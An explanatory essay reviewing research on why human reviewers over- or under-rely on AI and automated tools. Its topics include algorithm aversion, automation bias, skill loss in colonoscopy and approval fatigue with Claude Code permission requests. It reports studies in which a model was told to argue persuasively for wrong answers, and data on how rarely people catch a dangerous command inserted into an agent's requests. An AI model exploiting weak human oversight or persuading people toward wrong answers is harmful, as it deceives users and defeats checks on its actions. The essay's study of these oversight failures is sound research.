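Algorithm aversion means rejecting a tool, often after seeing it err, even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies of it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done, while a statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group saw how its own predictions turned out, another saw the model's results, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students.

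The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Among those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better than the person, and even they generally chose it less often than people who had not seen its predictions.

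Seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this. Seeing a person make larger errors clearly lowered their confidence in the person in only one of those studies. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the person chose the person.

Participants who had not seen the model's predictions were more confident in it than in a person. This helps to reconcile the studies with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found in its experiments that the aversion disappeared as the AI errors participants learned about became smaller.

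Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary how unfamiliar the errors were. Their model placed some students too high or too low, as any forecaster would, so the studies show that people react to errors but not that they react more to unfamiliar ones. Participants also had to choose one method for all ten students, while a reviewer can accept or reject each recommendation, which may make reviewers less averse to a tool. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that the size of the change allowed made little difference.

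Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer an explanation based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one feels larger than the same difference between two bad forecasts. If an error feels as bad as its square root, a tool that always misses by 4 points has a felt error of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 points the other half has an average felt error of only 1.5. Someone who judges by how errors feel will therefore choose the person, even though the person's average error is larger, at 4.5 points.

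By the same reasoning, people would be more averse to using a tool when outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best possible tool will rarely be almost exactly right. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, participants were indeed less likely to choose the best method when outcomes were random than when an equation determined them. Better technology would not remove this aversion, because the outcomes themselves are uncertain.

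Violence by a partner is hard to predict, yet Spanish police rarely override VioGén. They have to justify an override, whereas participants in these experiments could choose either method equally easily. The experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how often people override a tool whose answer is the default.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave participants an aid that identified faults in a system they were supervising. The aid's failures affected participants' trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. Some loss of trust is useful, because a reviewer who has just seen a tool fail may check the next few cases properly, but it becomes harmful when the reviewer starts rejecting good recommendations as well.

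### When people can account for the error

Older research on automated aids comes closer to testing the effect of unfamiliar errors. In two target-detection experiments, participants lost trust in an aid when it missed targets they found easy to see. If an aid misses an obvious target, people may reasonably wonder whether it will also miss the hard ones they need help with.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why an aid might err. That explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

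People may lose less trust in a tool after a strange error if they can explain it, but the explanation can also restore trust in a bad tool. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors that a tool misread an X-ray because of a metal token in the corner. The doctors may feel they understand the tool again, even though they have learned only one cause of its errors and may not know the others. To rely on the tool appropriately, they would also need to know how often such tokens appear and how accurate the tool is without them.

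### Trusting a tool where it fails

People can also expect too much of a tool because it has done well on something that looks similar. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, but decides that the second is good at mathematics in general and uses it for all three types of question. With 100 questions of each type, the first model answers all 100 of its questions correctly, while the second, though more capable, answers 100 of its 300 incorrectly.

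To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The changes they did make were regular enough that BERT, an older language model trained on these judgements, could predict from the text of two questions whether a person would revise an estimate, with an AUC of 0.81.

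BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from errors than from successes. Across random pairs of questions, the predicted chance that someone would revise an estimate was 46% after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People learned little about a hard question from a correct answer to an easy one, but an error on the easy question could lower their expectations for the hard one. This supports the premise that people predict a tool's performance from their experience of it.

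People's predictions were sometimes badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out each football player's position after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed. The model also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. If *b* is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly, the score for that question is

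right answer: b

wrong answer: α(1 − b)

The weight α represents how much the user wants to avoid misplaced trust. The user will use the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so a user with α = 1 needs to be 50% sure and one with α = 99 needs to be 99% sure. The final score is a fraction of the score that perfect expectations would get.

| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | User needs to be 99% sure |
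|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for the user who needed to be 50% sure and worst for the one who needed to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when the stakes are high, the most capable models can do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people choose to give them.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that people were no better at anticipating the errors of the most capable model than those of a weak one. This would matter in an office where staff stop checking as a tool improves. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions a model got wrong, and a score of 0.379 means people would be about 63% sure of GPT-4's answers to those questions. For Alpaca, a much weaker model, the figure is about 61%. Each model is also scored only against its own mistakes,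 so making fewer of them does not improve GPT-4's score. BERT supplied the beliefs in this part of the study, each based on a single earlier answer, and nobody chose where to use a model.

### A direct test of strange errors

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the number of errors and their strangeness separately. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, either all among the simplest diagrams or all among the most complex.

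Participants then wrote prompts for new diagrams and bid to have the tool draw them. A correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. The software picked a random price for each diagram, and participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought using the tool was worth.

Average bids fell as participants saw more errors, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The strangeness of the errors made little difference. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap did not widen when there were several errors. Anthis and colleagues had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more and that the gap would widen with more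 errors, partly because two earlier studies had found that people considered a model less accurate after it made errors on easy tasks.

The experiment could still have missed a small effect, since Anthis and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. In a survey, participants who saw errors on easy diagrams did show a larger drop in their expectations of what AI could do for them. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, so the strangeness of an error may matter more to people who know little about AI.

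Average bids also cannot show whether participants learned where the tool failed. A participant who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, yet have the same average as one who noticed nothing. Reviewers most need to distinguish between such cases.

Participants' bids changed only slightly even with the number of errors. If the tool kept the success rate they had seen, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The average bid fell by only 6 cents between the two, so participants undervalued the tool most when it had made the fewest errors. Some may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt.

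Anthis and colleagues suggest that two properties of an error pattern matter. *Alignment* is how well the pattern fits what the user expected. *Clarity* is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. A few examples are enough to make an expected pattern clear, but an unexpected one can also become clear if it is easy to notice or the user has enough experience. For example, a calculator multiplies faster than any person and can't hold a conversation, but people use one without hesitation because they know what it does.

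In the experiment, errors on simple diagrams were unexpected but easy to notice. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then received a summary of the results. This could explain why the strangeness of the errors hardly affected the bids. Anthis and colleagues have not tested this explanation, but propose an experiment in which errors either occur at random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect an unclear pattern to lower reliance more than an unexpected one.

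If they are right, the result should not reassure hospitals much. A doctor has no reason to look at a metal token or a change of scanner, so these are more like the unusual character than a simple diagram. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so it is too early to say that the strangeness of an error doesn't matter.

### Learning from being told the answer

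Experience could correct misplaced reliance if people noticed when a tool was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often participants gave in.

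Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one participants were unsure about in the first two experiments, and one they had answered correctly and with great confidence in the third.

| Fifth question | Right answers given after each conversation | Gave in to an adviser that had always been right | Gave in to an adviser that had always been wrong |
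|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. When people didn't learn the answers, four wrong answers in a row made no clear difference to their reliance, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even among those who learned the answers, most participants who were unsure about the fifth question still followed an adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions.

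Participants who didn't learn the answers noticed some of the false advice. In the earlier conversations of the second experiment, they resisted false claims more than true ones, and afterwards they said that the adviser with the worse record had been wrong more often. But this did not make them more sceptical of its next answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade in it, while those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

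The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants learned the right answers. They gave in to the model in 83% of conversations and to human advisers in 65%. Trust in the model was already high in the first conversation, so a good record could raise it only a little, but a mixed record lowered it. Participants gave in to the model 90% of the time after four right answers, compared with 55% after two right and two wrong. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

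This is consistent with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also learned the true result after each prediction and judged the model harshly for its errors. It suggests that office staff may turn against a good tool when they learn outcomes quickly and clearly, but are more likely to keep trusting a bad one when they don't, as with a benefits officer who never hears what happened to a claimant.

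The experiments probably exaggerate how easily a tool can mislead a professional. Jones and colleagues instructed the models to be persuasive, most participants were students with no money at stake, and all five conversations took place in one session. When the adviser stated an answer without arguing for it, far fewer people gave in (17% compared with 42% in the third experiment). This is somewhat reassuring for risk scores, but less so for tools that draft a ruling with reasons.

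### Physicians with the evidence in front of them

Outcomes don't help people who can't interpret them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

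In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug at 68 and 47, although the correct rating was 0.

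Part of the reason may be that the physicians' own decisions made the false labels look right. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of them received a drug that worked. To discover that the labels were meaningless, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. The average physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which made it hard to judge how much the drug helped that group.

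This cannot explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the physician did. These physicians had seen enough untreated patients recover to doubt both the labels and the drug.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental or already validated. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But this defence fits the physicians' treatment decisions better than their ratings of how well the drug had worked.

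The experiments had no group in which the labels came from a person, so they don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular. An earlier version with members of the public and no mention of AI produced similar results. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability had no clear effect on how often they gave the drug.

The physicians learned less from outcomes than Jones and colleagues' participants did, although they saw more of them. One difference is that those participants learned directly that the adviser's answer was wrong, whereas the physicians had to work this out from recovery rates across 60 patients. Most errors in risk scores also show up only across many cases, since one further attack does not prove a low rating wrong.

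### When an update moves the errors

Someone who has learned which cases a tool gets wrong can lose the benefit of that knowledge when the supplier changes the tool. Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make a tool more accurate overall while introducing errors in cases the old version got right. Users who still trust the tool in those cases will accept the new errors.

Suppose a hospital's tool handles 1,000 patients, 200 of them children. It is right about all 800 adults but only 100 of the children. A doctor who has learned this accepts the tool's advice on adults but decides the children's cases personally, and gets 180 of them right. The table compares two possible updates to the tool, assuming the doctor continues to work this way.

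| Version | Adults right | Children right | Tool alone | Tool and doctor together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 800 | 100 | 900 | 980 |
| Update A | 760 | 190 | 950 | 940 |
| Update B | 800 | 130 | 930 | 980 |

Update A makes the tool much more accurate but leads to 40 fewer correct decisions, because the doctor has no reason to check the adults. The tool is less accurate with update B than with update A, but the doctor's habits still work. Update A would score higher in an evaluation of the tool alone.

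*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* considers this problem for predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. A developer can reduce it by penalising new errors more heavily during training, which usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Bansal and colleagues showed, in a simple setting, that a model trained to account for the user's expectations can lead to better joint decisions than the most accurate model.

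The doctor in the example could also adapt to update A. Accepting every recommendation would give 950 correct decisions, and learning which adults the new version gets wrong could give more. But the doctor would first have to know that the tool had changed, and then find 40 errors among 800 adults, a group for whom the tool had always been right before.

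## Why reviewers stop catching errors

Knowing where a tool tends to fail doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped checking its recommendations. Experiments since the 1990s have shown that people supervising an automated system often shift their attention to other work, and that a wrong recommendation can mislead them even when they are paying attention. There is weaker evidence that they also lose the skill they would need to disagree with the system.

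### Rare failures and competing tasks

Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds any error. If a tool is wrong in one case in ten, the reviewer finds an error for every 100 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong in one case in 100, each error takes 1,000 minutes to find, or about two working days. Most reviewers have other work waiting, so it can be sensible to check less as a tool improves, depending on how much harm a missed error would do. Two days is too long to spend finding one misspelt address, but not too long to spend finding one case in which the police were about to send a woman home to a violent husband.

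*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Forty people ran a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant detection rate were much worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with a changing rate.

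Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so people may become complacent about any tool that performs steadily, even if it is steadily poor. This complicates the view of Zerilli and colleagues that users stay alert when a tool often makes mistakes.

When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They did this badly only when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. Bainbridge described a different problem, in which a person with nothing else to do tires of watching a quiet display.

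In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also argued that automation bias depends on attention much as complacency does. On this account, a Spanish officer responsible for more than 100 women is more likely to miss a bad VioGén rating than a colleague responsible for ten, even if both trust the tool equally.

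A user can know about a system's limits and still stop watching it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot system in 2016. He became so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he said he knew this was not a recommended use. Within weeks, a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

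### How a score anchors judgement

Reviewers who do study a case may still be influenced by the first number they see. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, judges threw a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low number.

Risk scores can have a similar effect. In another experiment, online participants read profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and rated each person's risk of reoffending. They also saw a score from COMPAS, a tool many American courts consult. The researchers had lowered the scores by up to three points for one group and raised them by up to three for the other. Both groups read the same profiles, but the first group's ratings averaged 3.88 out of 10 and the second's averaged 5.96.

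Unlike a dice roll, a risk score is evidence, so moving a rating towards it isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had altered the scores. An earlier experiment with the same profiles and unaltered scores suggests that people gave COMPAS too little weight. The tool was right about 65% of defendants, while participants were right about 54% without it and 51% with it. The difference between the participants' two results could be due to chance. The two experiments show that a wrong score can carry over into a person's own rating, and that seeing a score more accurate than human judgment does not necessarily improve people's predictions.

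Anchoring is also hard to find in an agency's records. Suppose an officer would have rated a woman's risk as "high", but sees the tool's rating of "low" and raises it only to "medium". The system records an override, which looks like independent judgement, even though the officer's rating is lower than it would have been without the tool.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. Kahn and colleagues define an error of omission as failing to act because the system gave no alert, and an error of commission as following a wrong instruction from it. A doctor makes the first error by overlooking a tumour that the software did not mark, and the second by diagnosing a tumour because the software marked a harmless shadow.

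The classic experiment on both errors appeared in a journal in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the data. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right.

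| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 for which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka does not list the "about 6" separately. It is what remains of the total after the other two rows.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though a glance at the gauges would have shown the errors. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

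The aid still improved the overall result, because the students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the other 12. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on about one event in five, it would have given no net benefit. An agency that looked only at total performance would have been right to keep this aid, but would not have noticed that its staff were following about two in three of the aid's wrong instructions.

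The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated about 82% on average. They thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong, yet they followed most of the instructions that were actually wrong. Excessive trust therefore does not explain these results well, and surveys of how much staff trust a tool may be a poor measure of whether they check it.

Later experiments with fault-finding aids suggest that a person can make an error of commission, which means following a wrong recommendation, in three ways. They may not check the other evidence, they may check it and discount it, or they may look at it without taking it in. A computer log of whether a reviewer opened the file can reveal only the first.

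A whole organisation can do great harm when it discounts evidence. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The system, which wasn't AI, made money appear to be missing. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong, despite substantial evidence that it was.

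### Doctors with a failing tool

The students in the flight simulator had little expertise and nothing at stake. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) tested 48 people with medical training (18 final-year students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors). Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI tool. They were told that the tool had been 96% accurate in validation.

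The researchers edited the recommendations so that the tool appeared to break down. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they classified each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

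Participants' accuracy with the tool fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong, so participants could be right only by overriding the tool, which means they caught 58% of its errors. They did much better than the tool would have done alone, but worse than they would have done without it. Some participants classified the sounds before seeing the recommendations, and the accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder.

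Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

In the last ten recordings, participants who judged before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Anchoring is a poor explanation, because the participants who judged first had already committed to an answer before the tool gave its own, and many then abandoned a correct one.

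Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that disagreement made participants doubt themselves more than the tool. Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers did not become less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the tool. Such self-doubt was reasonable in any single case, since a doctor who is right 80% of the time and knows only that a 96% accurate tool disagrees should usually defer to it.

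But participants who judged first could have noticed the change if they had counted their disagreements with the tool. If such a doctor's errors are independent of the tool's, the two will disagree on about two recordings in ten while the tool works as advertised, and on about eight in ten once it is always wrong.

The experiment cannot show how doctors would respond to a more ordinary fault. A real tool might deteriorate over months and for only some patients, which would probably be harder to notice. In the experiment, the tool's accuracy fell within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and the last stage combined total failure with mismatched pictures, so their effects cannot be separated. Participants also had no patient to examine.

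### Wrong advice from a machine or from anyone

Experienced specialists can follow wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

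Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who have learned how language models fail are better at catching the models' errors. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what these models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

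Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. They did so even though the physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations.

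Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors make diagnoses, object that results like these may show only that wrong information misleads people, whatever its source. A colleague's mistaken note may mislead a doctor in the same way, and that would not be automation bias.

The trial cannot resolve this objection, because every physician in it received advice from the same model and none worked without advice. If the physicians would have scored 73% on their own, the flawed recommendations neither helped nor harmed them overall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence that relying on AI impairs doctors' performance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

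An experiment to settle the matter would need three groups diagnosing the same cases. One would work without advice, another would receive wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI tool, and the last would receive identical advice labelled as coming from a colleague. If both groups with advice did equally badly and worse than the group without it, the wrong information itself would explain the extra errors. If the AI group did worst, people would be giving the advice extra weight because it came from a machine.

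In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, and two of the eight pieces were wrong. The researchers told half of the participants that the advice came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

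Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI system made no significant difference. Of the physicians in internal or emergency medicine, 42% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, as did 28% of the radiologists. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI system, but they followed it just as much. These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but the experiment had no group without advice, so it could not show how much harm the wrong advice did.

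The source of advice may matter more in other settings. Jones and colleagues found that people gave in to GPT-5 more often than to human advisers, although GPT-5's arguments may simply have been better. No experiment on doctors has yet combined all three groups.

Even if people follow a machine no more readily than a colleague, a tool can mislead them far more often. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas a tool may give its answer before they have looked. Colleagues can also say how sure they are and answer questions. A tool gives advice about every patient and may repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it. The objection that doctors follow colleagues just as readily mainly affects how a hospital should respond. If wrong advice from any source can mislead doctors, teaching them to be suspicious of AI in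 particular will not be enough.

### Skill without practice

Even an attentive reviewer needs to be able to recognise an error. Bainbridge expected this ability to fade once a machine did most of the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Hospitals measure doctors' performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that marked suspicious areas on the screen raised this rate from 40% to 55%.

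Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who were used to working with AI performed without it. They noted that regular use could either train doctors or erode their skills. At Polish centres that had introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

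The study compared two periods and had no centre that went without AI, so other changes between the periods could also explain the fall. For example, the centres examined many more patients in the second period, and the doctors may have been more tired. The detection rate with AI also suggests that something besides skill changed. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, it was 25.3% in the second period, lower than the rate before the software arrived. If the software had helped as much as it did in the randomised trial, it should have more than made up for a six-point loss of skill.

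*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian study, notes that recent research under ordinary conditions has cast doubt on the benefits of AI that randomised trials found. Another observational study, published a few weeks after the Polish one, found that doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

Doctors may also have made less effort without losing any skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was concerned that specialists might put less effort into their own decisions once they could rely on AI. This seems plausible because the change appeared within three months in experienced doctors. Hospitals could distinguish the two explanations by switching the software off for a longer period, since effort could return within days but lost skill would take practice to recover.

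The six-point fall is therefore a reason to measure doctors' performance without AI, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much skill they lose by using it. Reviewers of benefit claims or risk scores could lose skill in the same way, but their employers would find the loss harder to detect because no one routinely measures how well they decide without the tool.

Beginners may face a greater risk than experienced staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who use AI for a task from the start may never develop the knowledge needed to step in when the AI fails. A study of experienced doctors over a few months cannot test this.

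### Approval fatigue

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, which has made the reviewer's job more repetitive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. A developer may receive dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day, usually while trying to do something else. Approval fatigue is the habit of granting them without reading them carefully.

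Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They are not necessarily careless, since most commands are safe. But when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of them. Plans are less frequent and easier to understand than commands, and users may reject one because they changed their minds rather than because they found an error. Even so, the difference suggests that people will still disagree when the question seems worth their time.

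Many users have stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that automatically approve certain commands, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. This was in effect a catch trial, a deliberately wrong output inserted to test attention. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in the session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

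Some of this decline may reflect differences between the testers, since people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than at work. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obvious.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check called auto mode. The company has a commercial interest in the change, since fewer interruptions let its agent do more work. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

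Careless approvals may also affect later models. Developers commonly train models on people's reactions to their output, so if a user approves an action without reading the request, a model could learn that the action was acceptable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that poor oversight could reinforce itself in this way.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when a high-stakes change affects the systems a business runs on. Because auto mode handles routine commands, these reviewers will have fewer requests to tire them, but they will also get less practice reading requests.

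## Dividing decisions between the tool and the person

Auto mode removes most commands from the reviewer's workload instead of asking for closer attention. Zerilli and colleagues recommended a similar approach for decision tools in general. They doubt that anything can stop people from becoming complacent when a machine is usually right, so they look for arrangements in which complacency does little harm. An agency can use plainly less reliable tools, which staff will keep checking because they don't fully trust them. It can also automate only parts of a decision, or wait for a tool that is nearly perfect and clearly better than people. Zerilli and colleagues prefer to combine the last two options, so that nearly perfect tools handle some parts of a decision and a person handles the rest without monitoring the tools.

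### Less reliable tools

Zerilli and colleagues argue that deliberately choosing a worse tool can make sense, because even a poor tool can help if it has information that people lack. A program that predicts reoffending, for example, draws on far more past cases than a judge could study. The judge still has to answer the same question, so the judge and the program share the decision instead of dividing it. Zerilli and colleagues also warn that such tools tend to improve gradually, and that staff may start to relax without anyone noticing.

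The option works only if people realise that the tool is poor, and often they don't. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation became complacent even about a routine that was consistently unreliable. Few participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned that the tool had become worse. People who never learned the right answers followed a bad adviser about as readily as a good one. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when researchers tested it independently. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and everyday use had not exposed the problem.

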